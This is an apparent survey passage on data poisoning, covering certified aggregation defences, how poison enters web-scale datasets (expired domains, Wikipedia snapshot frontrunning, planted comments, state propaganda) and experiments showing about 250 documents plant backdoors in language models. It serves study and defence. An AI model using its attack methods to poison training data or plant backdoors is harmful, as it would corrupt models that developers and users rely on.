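Suppose 250 models vote on a photograph, with 150 votes for "stop sign", 60 for "speed limit" and 40 for other signs. The gap is 90 votes, so the radius is 45. Changes in 45 different parts of the training data could tie the vote at 105 each, and a change in a 46th part could reverse it. If ties went to the runner-up, the radius would be 44.

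This calculation holds regardless of what the poison looks like or how the networks learn, even if the attacker knows the hash function. Putting 1,000 poisoned examples into the same part would change only one vote.

The argument also applies when the training data is already poisoned. If the 150–60 vote came from poisoned data and the attacker inserted no more than 45 examples, training without those examples would have given the same prediction, although that prediction may still be wrong. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this covers backdoors too, provided that the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data.

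Replacing an example counts as two changes, because the attacker removes the old example from one part and may insert the new one into another. A radius of 45 therefore guarantees safety against only 22 replacements. Changing only an example's label counts as one change if the hash ignores labels, since the example stays in its part.

### The price in accuracy

Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. The median radius in the table is the number of insertions or removals at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

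| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23% | 45% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | about 780 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | about 390 | 36% | 56% | 4 |

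On MNIST, voting combines models that are right half the time into a classifier that is right 93% of the time, much as bagging improved Breiman's decision trees. CIFAR-10 is harder to learn from a few hundred images. Jordan's small networks averaged 94% when trained on the whole dataset, so even the 50-part version is about 24 points less accurate, but it certifies the median image against changes to 0.018% of the data.

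Splitting the data into more parts raises the highest possible radius, which is half the number of parts, but weakens each model. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 parts lowered the median radius from 9 to 5. The extra parts helped only against larger attacks. With 20 insertions or removals, the 250-part version certified 34% of test images, compared with 19% for the 50-part version.

A certified radius of 9 is well below the number of images that attackers have poisoned on CIFAR-10, such as 64 for a one-pixel backdoor or 500 for gradient matching. Those attacks might still fail against the vote, because the certificate assumes that every poisoned example gives the attacker full control of a model, and most don't.

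Partitioning loses far less accuracy if the attacker can change only labels. Levine and Feizi's second method trains every model on all the images without their labels, and divides only the labels among the parts. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, it reached 89% accuracy and a median radius of 392 changed labels. Its guarantee assumes that the images are trustworthy, so it doesn't cover clean-label poison.

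### Random samples and overlapping parts

Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, kept bagging's random draws but made the samples very small. If an attacker replaces $r$ of $n$ training examples, a random sample of $s$ examples contains none of the replacements with probability $(1 - r/n)^s$. For 100 replacements in MNIST's 60,000 images and samples of 100, that is about 85%. The models trained on the other 15% of samples might all switch their votes from the winning class to the runner-up, so the prediction is safe if the gap in vote share exceeds 31 percentage points. Under these conditions, Jia and colleagues certified correct predictions for 91.1% of test images.

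Calculating the true vote share would require training on every possible sample, so Jia and colleagues estimated it from 1,000 models. They allowed a 0.1% chance that at least one certificate in the test set was wrong. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) points out that this risk accumulates in a deployed system that keeps receiving new inputs. It also compares published results on CIFAR-10, where, with 10 poisoned examples, Deep Partition Aggregation certified 46% of images and the randomised methods certified less than 40%. The comparison is fair for inserted examples, but Jia and colleagues count a replacement as one change, not two.

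Wang and colleagues' own method lets the parts overlap. It cuts the data into $kd$ small pieces and trains $kd$ models on $d$ pieces each, so every model sees as much data as before and every example reaches $d$ models. A poisoned example still reaches one in $k$ models, but the bound is tighter because it accounts for which models those are and how they already vote. Take $k = 50$ and $d = 16$, and suppose that of the 16 models containing a certain piece, eight vote for the winner, four for the runner-up and four for other classes. Switching a vote from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap by two, and switching one from another class narrows it by one. Poisoning that piece can therefore narrow the gap by at most 20 votes, rather than the 32 that would be possible if all 16 models had voted for the winner.

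On CIFAR-10 with $k = 50$ and $d = 32$, this raised the share of images certified against ten changes from 46.4% to 50.3%, without lowering accuracy. It required training 1,600 models instead of 50.

### The lethal dose conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit on how much poisoning any defence can tolerate. It conjectures that if even the most data-efficient learning method needs $n$ clean examples to get a certain prediction right, no defence can tolerate more than roughly $N/n$ poisoned examples in a training set of $N$. For a prediction that needs 1,000 clean examples and a training set of 50,000, the limit is around 50, up to a constant factor. With 50 poisoned examples in the training set, a random draw of 1,000 examples contains one of them on average.

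They proved this in three simplified settings. In one, the inputs fall into clear groups and the learner only has to name the groups. In another, it has to memorise every input separately. In the third, each class is a round cloud of points with an unknown centre. The reasoning is close to Kearns and Li's. Two possible sources of data can call for different answers but differ in only a share $\delta$ of their examples. A learner then needs at least on the order of $1/\delta$ clean examples to tell them apart, and an attacker who changes about $\delta N$ examples can make one look exactly like the other.

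If the conjecture is right, Deep Partition Aggregation is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. It can split the data into $N/n$ parts of $n$ examples, each just large enough to learn from, and the radius can approach half the number of parts. Further progress would then have to come from learning more from less data. Wang and colleagues tried this by varying the training images more heavily, with automatically chosen crops, colours and distortions. At similar accuracy, the tolerated attack size doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on traffic signs. This is weak evidence for the conjecture, because the certificate improves whenever small parts yield better models, whether or not another defence could do better still.

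In an extreme case, Levine and Feizi gave each model only one label for telling handwritten ones from sevens. One was enough because a clustering algorithm had already sorted the unlabelled images into two groups, so labelling one group also identified the other. The models' vote was 95.5% accurate, and changing up to 5,952 of the 13,007 labels could not alter any correct prediction.

The conjecture concerns one chosen input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that it overestimates attackers who want to lower overall accuracy, because poison that works on one input may not work on another. Certified radii have the same limitation. If an attacker can flip either of two predictions but not both, neither prediction is certified, even though one of them will stay unchanged. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective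 Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, therefore calculate the largest number of predictions that a single poisoned dataset can change.

### Differential privacy

Researchers developed differential privacy to protect the people in a dataset. Someone who sees the trained model should learn very little about whether any one person's record was in the training data. A randomised training procedure $A$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example and any set of outcomes $S$,

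$$\Pr[A(D') \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D) \in S].$$

Ma, Zhu and Hsu showed in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) that differential privacy also limits poisoning. Suppose training on clean data has a 0.1% chance of producing a model that approves a fraudster's loan. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one poisoned example can raise that chance to at most about 0.11%.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the attacker changes more examples. Changing $m$ examples means applying the inequality $m$ times, which gives a factor of $e^{m\varepsilon}$. Ten poisoned examples could raise the loan probability to 0.27%, and 50 could raise it to 15%. With 70, the formula gives more than 100%, so no guarantee remains. Bousquet and Elisseeff's stability limit weakens only in proportion to the number of changed examples.

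A smaller $\varepsilon$ would extend the guarantee, but it requires more noise in training, which lowers accuracy. Most deep-learning versions use a looser definition that adds a small probability $\delta$ to the right-hand side. Under that definition, Ma and colleagues' bound no longer rules out complete success for an attacker who changes enough examples.

Jia and colleagues compared differential privacy with bagging on the ones and sevens. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and 50 poisoned examples, the factor is $e^{15}$, or about 3.3 million, and differential privacy certified none of the test images, while bagging certified 96.95% of them. Differential privacy may still protect a model more than anyone can prove, since the attacks Ma and colleagues tried did less damage than their theorem allows.

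Recent work uses the mathematics of privacy to certify defences against backdoors. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) considers an attacker who changes both the training data and the inputs the model later classifies. The defender randomises training or splits the data, then adds random noise to each input before classifying it. The paper combines these steps into one guarantee using methods for adding up privacy losses, and demonstrates it on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The guarantee covers only small changes to the input, so it suits a faint trigger pattern better than a large sticker. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) uses one certification framework for poisoning, privacy and unlearning, which means removing the influence of chosen training data from a model.

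### Voting with language models

Splitting a language model's pretraining data would greatly reduce quality. Souly and colleagues planted 250 poisoned documents in datasets of up to 260 billion tokens. Guaranteeing a prediction against that many documents requires a lead of 500 votes, so it would take at least 500 models, and exactly 500 would be enough only if they all agreed. Split among 500 models, 260 billion tokens would give each about 520 million, whereas van der Wal and colleagues used 300 billion to train models of 14 million parameters. Giving each of the 500 models its own 260 billion tokens would take 130 trillion tokens of separate text.

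Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, split only the post-training data and started every model from the same pretrained model. They also needed a way for the models to vote on free text, which is difficult because a 100-token answer has a vast number of possible wordings, and models that agree on the substance may phrase it differently. If each model writes a whole phrase before voting, the votes split among different wordings and the gap shrinks. If the models vote on one token at a time, each vote must finish before they can continue from the winning text. The guarantee for the whole passage is then only as strong as the one for its weakest token, because changing one token can change everything after it.

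Many changes of wording are harmless, so Ghitu and Wicker also certify that an attacker cannot produce one specified harmful output. If the 250 votes in the earlier example were for the next token and a harmful token had none, the attacker could make the runner-up win by moving 46 votes. To make the harmful token win, the attacker would have to move 76 votes to it from the original winner, leaving the original winner with 74.

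Their largest experiment certified an agent's choice of software tools. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on each. The median radius was 249, almost the maximum of 250, so an attacker would have to poison about 0.5% of the examples to change a typical choice. The vote was correct 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Running all 500 models in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made this about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median radius to 163.

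The models probably agreed so often partly because they shared a pretrained model. If someone had poisoned that model, all 500 could inherit the same backdoor and vote for the attacker's chosen label. The certificate would not cover this attack.

The guarantees were much weaker for ordinary conversation. Ghitu and Wicker trained three models on people's comparisons between answers, with the data divided into 20 parts. Simple voting guaranteed the exact wording of only about the first six tokens on average with one poisoned example, and half a token or less with nine. Blocking a specified unsafe answer was easier, and was guaranteed for 20 to 25 tokens with one poisoned example and eight or nine tokens with nine poisoned examples. But an attacker could aim for a differently worded answer that was just as unsafe.

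They also tried a practical attack that poisoned 10% of the comparisons, far beyond any certified radius. Voting lowered its success rate in every test, in one case from 48.9% to 5.7%. Every part of the data contained poison, so the improvement cannot come from confining the poison to a few parts. A more likely reason is that the attack never succeeded more than half the time on a single model, and voting suppresses answers that only a minority of models give.

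## 2023–2026: How poison enters datasets collected from the web

Most poisoning research before 2023 assumed that an attacker could already change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider with little money could do this, both of which exploit how people publish large datasets.

### Expired web addresses

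Many image datasets are published as lists of web addresses, without the images themselves. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million addresses with captions, and anyone who wants to train on it downloads the pictures from the original sites. Publishing only the list saves storage and avoids some copyright and privacy problems. But the sites can change after the list is published, so a later download may contain different pictures from the ones the dataset's makers saw. Carlini and colleagues use the term "split-view poisoning" for an attack that exploits this difference.

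An attacker can control the pictures by buying the domain that hosts them. Owners must renew domain names regularly, and when one lapses, anyone can register it and serve new images from the old addresses. Checks in 2022 found that expired domains hosted 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M and 1.51% of those in COYO-700M, a similar dataset. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of either dataset, which is about 41,000 images in LAION-400M or 75,000 in COYO-700M.

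Older lists had a larger share of their images on expired domains. These domains hosted 6.48% of PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces from 2010. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and even on the day of its release an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

To find out whether people still downloaded such lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and recorded the requests, answering each with an error message. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

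Someone who buys a domain controls its images but not their captions, which are part of the published list. Carlini and Terzis had chosen both images and captions in their earlier attack on image–caption models. To test the weaker attack, Carlini and colleagues looked for images with useful captions on domains they could have bought for $1,000, and replaced those images in their own copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the trained model put a chosen picture in the wrong class 60% of the time, though this figure is rough because they tried only ten target classes. A similar attack made an image generator's safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

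To check whether someone had already done this, they also looked for domains where both the owner and the pictures had changed. The only match in a dataset of 3.3 million images belonged to a speculator who was showing adverts. They inspected a few thousand domains from LAION-400M and found nothing malicious.

The proposed defence is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The dataset's maker publishes a hash for each image, and the downloader discards any image whose hash no longer matches. Six of the datasets adopted this. The check reliably catches replaced images, but also rejects images that a site has resized or saved in another format. Of the 3.3 million images above, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the available images.

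A perceptual hash tolerates small changes such as resizing, but attackers can design a poisoned image to match it. Neither kind of hash helps if the image was already poisoned when the dataset's maker computed it, or if the maker is dishonest.

### Wikipedia snapshots

Wikipedia doesn't allow developers to crawl its live site for training data, and instead publishes regular snapshots of all its articles. Editors undo most vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot taken before then preserves it permanently. An attacker who knows when the snapshot will reach an article can edit the article just beforehand, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning.

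The snapshot software went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when it would reach an article to within about 30 minutes. They combined these predictions with records of how quickly editors had undone past edits, and estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits to the English Wikipedia would end up in the snapshot. The estimated rate was higher for 22 of 35 other languages, up to 25.3%, partly because snapshots of smaller editions are more predictable. These estimates assume a single attempt on each article. The researchers made no edits themselves, and Wikipedia would probably block an account that tried this on thousands of articles.

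Taking the snapshot in random order would make the timing unpredictable. If the process lasted 24 hours and editors took an average of 2.5 hours to find vandalism, a malicious edit would have roughly a 10% chance ($2.5/24$) of being live when the software reached the page. Another option is to hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in that time. Editors of the English edition made about 50% of their reversions within five minutes of the edit, and 90% within a day.

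Both defences depend on someone noticing the edit. They work less well for articles that few people watch, or when an attacker keeps restoring the edit from new accounts. They don't stop a false statement that looks correct to editors.

### Comments on other people's pages

Neither hashes nor delayed snapshots would do much for a general web crawl, because most pages have no trusted original version and no editors checking for vandalism. Public comments are one way to plant text in such a crawl. Graf and colleagues measured three rates in their July 2026 simulation: how often a page has comments, how often planted text survives extraction, and how often the page then passes the filters. Multiplied together, they give the chance that text aimed at a random page reaches the training data:

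$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013.$$

This is 0.13% of all pages (their introduction gives 0.15%), about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, the open dataset whose filters they used. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. To get that many into the training data, an attacker would have to try about $250/0.0013 \approx 190{,}000$ pages.

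Most of those attempts would be on pages with no comments at all. An attacker who skipped them would need to post on only about 6,300 pages. But no more than 23% of the pages with comments accepted comments without an account. An attacker without accounts who tried pages at random would need more than 800,000 attempts, assuming their comments survived at the same rate.

It is also unclear whether 250 comments would have the same effect as 250 whole documents. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments totaled about 420,000 tokens, whereas 250 comments of average length would total about 9,400 words.

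Graf and colleagues tested posting only on their own copies of common website software, not on live sites, which may have stronger protection against automated comments. The filtering rates come from one open set of filters, and commercial developers may use others. A language model rewrote the comments over several rounds, using feedback on which ones had survived, but the survival rate did not rise significantly. The filters score whole pages, so the attacker's few words probably matter less than the rest of the page.

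An attacker could also pay to place adverts on thousands of sites, but Graf and colleagues found no text adverts in the more than one million advertising slots they examined in Common Crawl. Nearly all the slots were empty because Common Crawl saves a page's source code without running the scripts that load adverts. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most adverts appeared in separate frames that text extraction doesn't read.

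Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested whether planted text would survive this, using pages that had already passed the filters:

| Planted text | Survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Claim that one company or product is better than another | 65.3% |
| Trigger phrase for a jailbreak | 6.7% |
| Random characters | 1.2% |
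| Exact repetition of an instruction | 1.0% |

Rewriting removed most of the triggers, but the harmful answers planted alongside them survived in 70% of cases. Rewriting is therefore much more effective against backdoors that need an exact string than against ordinary false claims. Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments separately from the rest of the page, and comparing successive crawls to find pages with new comments.

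### The Pravda network in Common Crawl

Propaganda is written in ordinary sentences, so it is well suited to surviving this kind of processing. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, has published millions of articles in many languages. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an audit released in April 2026 by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, found 37 English-language Pravda articles in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

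Even in a single monthly crawl of 2 billion pages, 40,000 pages would make up only 0.002%. They may be a larger share of the text on a narrow subject that few other sites cover.

DFRLab then gave the openings of known articles to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without post-training, to see whether it would complete the articles. The audit also covered RT, a Russian state broadcaster; Doppelgänger, a Russian influence campaign; and Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms.

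| Material | Presence in Common Crawl | Did the model reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda articles in English | About 40,000 by November 2025 | Most were too recent to test |
| RT article about "biolabs" in Ukraine | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Doppelgänger's news site | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | No |
| Articles on Glassbridge sites | Pages without the article text | No |
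| Press release on Glassbridge sites | Full text | Almost word for word |

The model's training data ended in December 2023, before Pravda published most of its articles. The audit therefore shows that Pravda material is available to developers who train on Common Crawl, but not that it has changed any model. DFRLab predicts that the material "will almost certainly skew" future answers.

Nearly 10,000 archived Doppelgänger pages left no detectable trace in the model, which is a reason for caution. Meta may have filtered them out, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them. The RT article is stronger evidence that propaganda reached training, although the model could have seen copies of it outside Common Crawl. Even if a model can complete an article from its first sentence, it may not repeat the article's claims when someone asks about Ukraine.

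DFRLab considers it almost certain that the Pravda network is meant to influence language models. The network's sites publish detailed lists of their pages, which makes the pages easy for crawlers to collect. This is weak evidence of intent, since anyone who wants a site to get visitors from search engines does the same. The articles on the Glassbridge sites seem to have stayed out of Common Crawl by accident, because they load only when a browser runs the page's scripts. The press releases on the same sites load without scripts, so the crawler saved their text.

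A chatbot can also repeat Pravda's claims without having trained on them. Many chatbots search the web before answering, and earlier investigations by NewsGuard and others found that Pravda articles had influenced such answers. The operator can stop this by blocking Pravda's domains from search results, but blocking them doesn't remove what the model has already learned. A tester can distinguish the two causes by asking the same question with web search turned off. If the false claim disappears, it probably came from search results. A claim about an event after the model's training data ended cannot have come from pretraining.

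*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers blocked unwanted domains in every language, citing a French government report on the Pravda network. For Russian, they also filtered some topics, arguing that Russian law suppresses opposing views and so leaves web text that reflects mainly the state's position. Blocking domains would not have corrected this, because the missing views were never published.

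### State media as a skewed sample

Government control of the media can skew training data even when nobody is trying to influence a model. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this in China in *State media control influences large language models*. They collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and about 200,000 articles from an official app, then searched for long passages with the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl.

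About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. That is 41 times the number from the Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the name. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, because other sites had copied the text. A developer who blocked the known government and news sites would therefore have missed most of the matching documents.

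Commercial models completed between 3% and almost 10% of distinctive phrases from this material when given the first half of each, so they had probably trained on it. Messing, a co-author, later found that newer models completed substantially more of these phrases. The newer models also completed more phrases from ordinary web text, so the increase may simply reflect better memorisation.

To test the effect of this text, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model that had seen little Chinese. They trained it on either scripted news, unscripted state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or a random sample of other Chinese web text. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to Chinese questions about China's leaders and institutions were more favourable than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference.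 The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but less so. The difference between the effects of scripted and unscripted news is the best evidence that the scripts themselves had an effect, because the two sets covered similar events.

The experiment probably overstates the effect the same articles would have in ordinary pretraining, where they would be a small part of a much larger mixture. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, a web page by the same team, shows that the effect spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems, such as Japanese.

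Waight and colleagues also compared 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. Commercial models described a government more favourably in the country's own language when its media were less free. This is a correlation, and people in those countries may write differently about their governments for other reasons. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) has since identified state media from 136 countries in pretraining data.

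Waight and colleagues believe the influence so far has been mostly unintentional, which would make it skewed sampling rather than poisoning. A developer who wants a sample of what Chinese speakers think gets only what they could publish, and a larger crawl of the same web would have the same gap. But a government that noticed the effect could start publishing documents to influence models, and those documents might look no different.

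### Artists, site owners and protesters

Some people poison their own work to discourage companies from training on it. Nightshade is a tool that slightly changes an image before an artist posts it. Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago described it in 2023 and released it as free software in January 2024. An altered picture of a dog still looks like a dog to a person, but its features in an image model resemble those of a cat. A model trained on enough such pictures, all correctly captioned, starts to draw cats when asked for dogs.

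In the experiments, fewer than 100 altered images were enough to corrupt the output of Stable Diffusion XL, a popular image generator, for one chosen prompt. So few can be enough because even a huge dataset may contain few pictures of any one subject. But Shan and colleagues chose the poisoned subject and added their images directly to the training data. Artists who act independently will alter pictures of many different subjects, and each picture must get through a developer's selection process. In 2025 another research team presented LightShed, which detects nearly all images altered by Nightshade and can remove much of the alteration. Developers can also keep using copies of datasets collected before Nightshade existed. There is no public evidence that Nightshade has damaged a commercial model, although it may still have made scraping more expensive.

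The protests of 2026 are broader. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, published in August, describes a growing online movement whose members hope to make future models useless by feeding them false or corrupted material. The experiments with 250 documents offer such campaigns some support, because they show that an attacker doesn't need to control a large share of the web. But those documents taught a model to misbehave after one trigger. Lowering a model's overall quality is much harder, and protesters who each write different false statements would not reinforce one another as identical poison does.

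Graf and colleagues' results also suggest a practical problem for protesters. Corrupted text is the easiest to remove, since rewriting eliminated about 99% of the random characters. Plausible false claims survive far better, but a protester who publishes convincing, incorrect medical advice to damage a chatbot may harm a reader long before any company trains on the page.

### Poisoned fine-tuning data and infected files

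Developers also download ready-made datasets and models, often from public repositories where anyone can upload files. These downloads can cause harm in several ways, which need different checks.

*Trained to betray* by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, published by Microsoft in November 2026, discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) used in post-training can hijack coding agents. The consequences include remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on someone else's computer. A backdoored chatbot can only produce bad text, but a coding agent may have permission to install software and run programs.

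An infected model file attacks the computer directly. Some file formats, such as Python's pickle, can contain instructions that run as soon as someone opens the file, so the attack can succeed even if the model inside is sound and nobody ever trains or uses it. A poisoned model may contain no malicious program. Instead, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains, the model has learned a rule about what to do when it encounters the trigger.

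An attacker can also plant a backdoor without poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes giving a capable agent model a hidden behaviour by editing fewer than ten of its neurons, and reports that advanced AI agents can detect such edits.

| Tampering | When the harm occurs | Useful checks |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned fine-tuning data | When the trained model encounters the trigger | Inspecting the data, testing the trained model |
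| Malware in a dataset or model file | When someone opens the file | Malware scans, file formats that cannot run code |
| Edited model weights | When the model encounters the trigger | Comparing the weights with the publisher's original |

Malware scanners look for harmful code, so a dataset of well-written but poisoned examples will normally pass. A hash can show that a download matches the publisher's file, which helps against tampering in transit but not if the publisher is the attacker.

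Developers can also introduce poison while making their own fine-tuning data. Many train agents on recordings of other agents using the web. If a page contains hidden instructions and the recorded agent follows them, the recording becomes an example of that behaviour for the next model to learn.

### Official guidance and law

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks recommends that dataset publishers provide cryptographic hashes and that downloaders check them, which is the defence Carlini and colleagues proposed against expired domains. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published joint guidance on AI data security with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance covers both routes that Carlini and colleagues found, and advises organisations to record where their data came from, use hashes to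 detect changes, and use digital signatures to confirm who approved each version. Organisations are not required to follow either document.

These measures verify a file's history but not the truth of its contents, so an authentic Pravda article with a complete provenance record is still propaganda. If a developer later learns about the Pravda network, the record lets them find every article from its sites and remove them before the next training run. Copies on other sites are harder to trace, as the Chinese news scripts showed.

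Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to take appropriate measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data or pretrained components. The high-risk category includes many systems used in hiring, education and law enforcement. The article sets no maximum poison rate and doesn't require any particular defence.

The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the date for most of these systems, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's language model can document its own fine-tuning data, but it depends on the model's developer for any record of the pretraining data.

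## 2023–2026: How much poison a language model needs

Until late 2025, studies of poisoned pretraining data generally assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker control of 0.1%.

### Early figures

The first experiments on language models reported the amount of poison as a share of the training data or as a count of examples, but seldom varied the two separately. Wan and colleagues, in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), poisoned the data used to teach T5, an older Google model, to follow instructions. About 100 poisoned examples were enough to make the model treat a chosen phrase as negative wherever it appeared.

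Human-preference data seemed harder to poison. Developers use people's comparisons between answers to train a reward model, then use its scores to train the language model. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr considered a dishonest annotator who prefers harmful answers whenever a trigger is present. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons cut the reward model's accuracy on triggered examples from 75% to 44%. But in models of up to 13 billion parameters, the attacker had to poison about 5% for the language model to learn to give harmful answers when the trigger was present.

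Bowen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on datasets in which at most 2% of the examples were poisoned. Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour more readily. The datasets did not grow with the models, so the experiment could not show whether extra clean data would have protected the larger models.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with false medical claims. For a dataset of 100 billion tokens, that meant 2,000 articles about vaccines, which cost $5 to generate. Harmful content in the model's answers rose by 4.8%, but the damage did not show in its scores on standard medical tests. They estimated that a similar attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would need 40,000 articles. That is 20 times as many articles for a dataset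 20 times larger, so the estimate assumes that an attack needs a fixed share of the training data.

### 250 documents at every size

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues tested the assumption by pretraining 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the best ratio for a fixed amount of computation, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that much text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained every configuration with three seeds.

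The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. To measure this, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text's tokens are. If the model gave the $T$ tokens of a continuation the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$, its perplexity is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\Big).$$

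A perplexity of 50 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. When perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger, the text was already visibly degraded.

With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every model size. With 250 or 500, it always worked, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up a share of the training data that was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest.

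The timing of the attack is also evidence against the idea that poisoning requires a fixed share of the training data. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, published training curves with the results. With 250 poisoned documents, the 2-billion-parameter model began to produce gibberish about 45% of the way through training, while the 600-million-parameter model began only at about 75%, although poison made up more of its data. With 500 documents, all four sizes learned the backdoor at nearly the same point in training. In most runs the change came after the model had trained on between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, which would explain why 100 were too few.

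Model size and dataset size grew together in the main comparison, so two effects could have cancelled out. Extra clean text might dilute the poison while a larger model learns more from each poisoned document. The runs with half and double the data help to separate these effects. At a fixed model size, a fourfold change in clean text made little difference to how many poisoned documents the model had to be trained on. No such runs were done at 7 or 13 billion parameters, so faster learning may still have offset dilution at those sizes.

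The result suggests that ordinary pretraining does not tolerate more poisoned examples as the dataset grows, although under the lethal dose conjecture the best possible defence could.

### Switching to German

Producing gibberish is a crude behaviour, so Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German. They continued pretraining a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on mixtures with 0.1% to 5% poisoned data. Models trained at different poison rates had similar backdoor success rates after training on the same number of poisoned examples.

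The amount of clean text the model had already seen also made little difference. Souly and colleagues poisoned copies of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 training batches, using the same small step size for each. All three learned the backdoor within four batches made up entirely of poison.

The model needed more poisoned examples in total when they made up a larger share of each batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates that include some poison. Each batch in these experiments held 1,024 examples, so 1,000 poisoned examples would fill about two batches at a density of 50% but about ten at 10%, giving the model five times as many poisoned updates to learn from. Poison from the open web would probably be spread thinly across batches anyway.

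After the poison stopped, training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. In one test the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so most of the loss came early. Backdoors that all started near 100% faded at different speeds depending on how the poison had been mixed in, but three examples were too few to find a pattern. Clean training also made the backdoor more precise, because some phrases that resembled the trigger activated it right after poisoning but soon stopped doing so. An attacker whose poison arrives early may therefore end up with a backdoor that is weaker but harder to trigger by accident.

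### Fine-tuning

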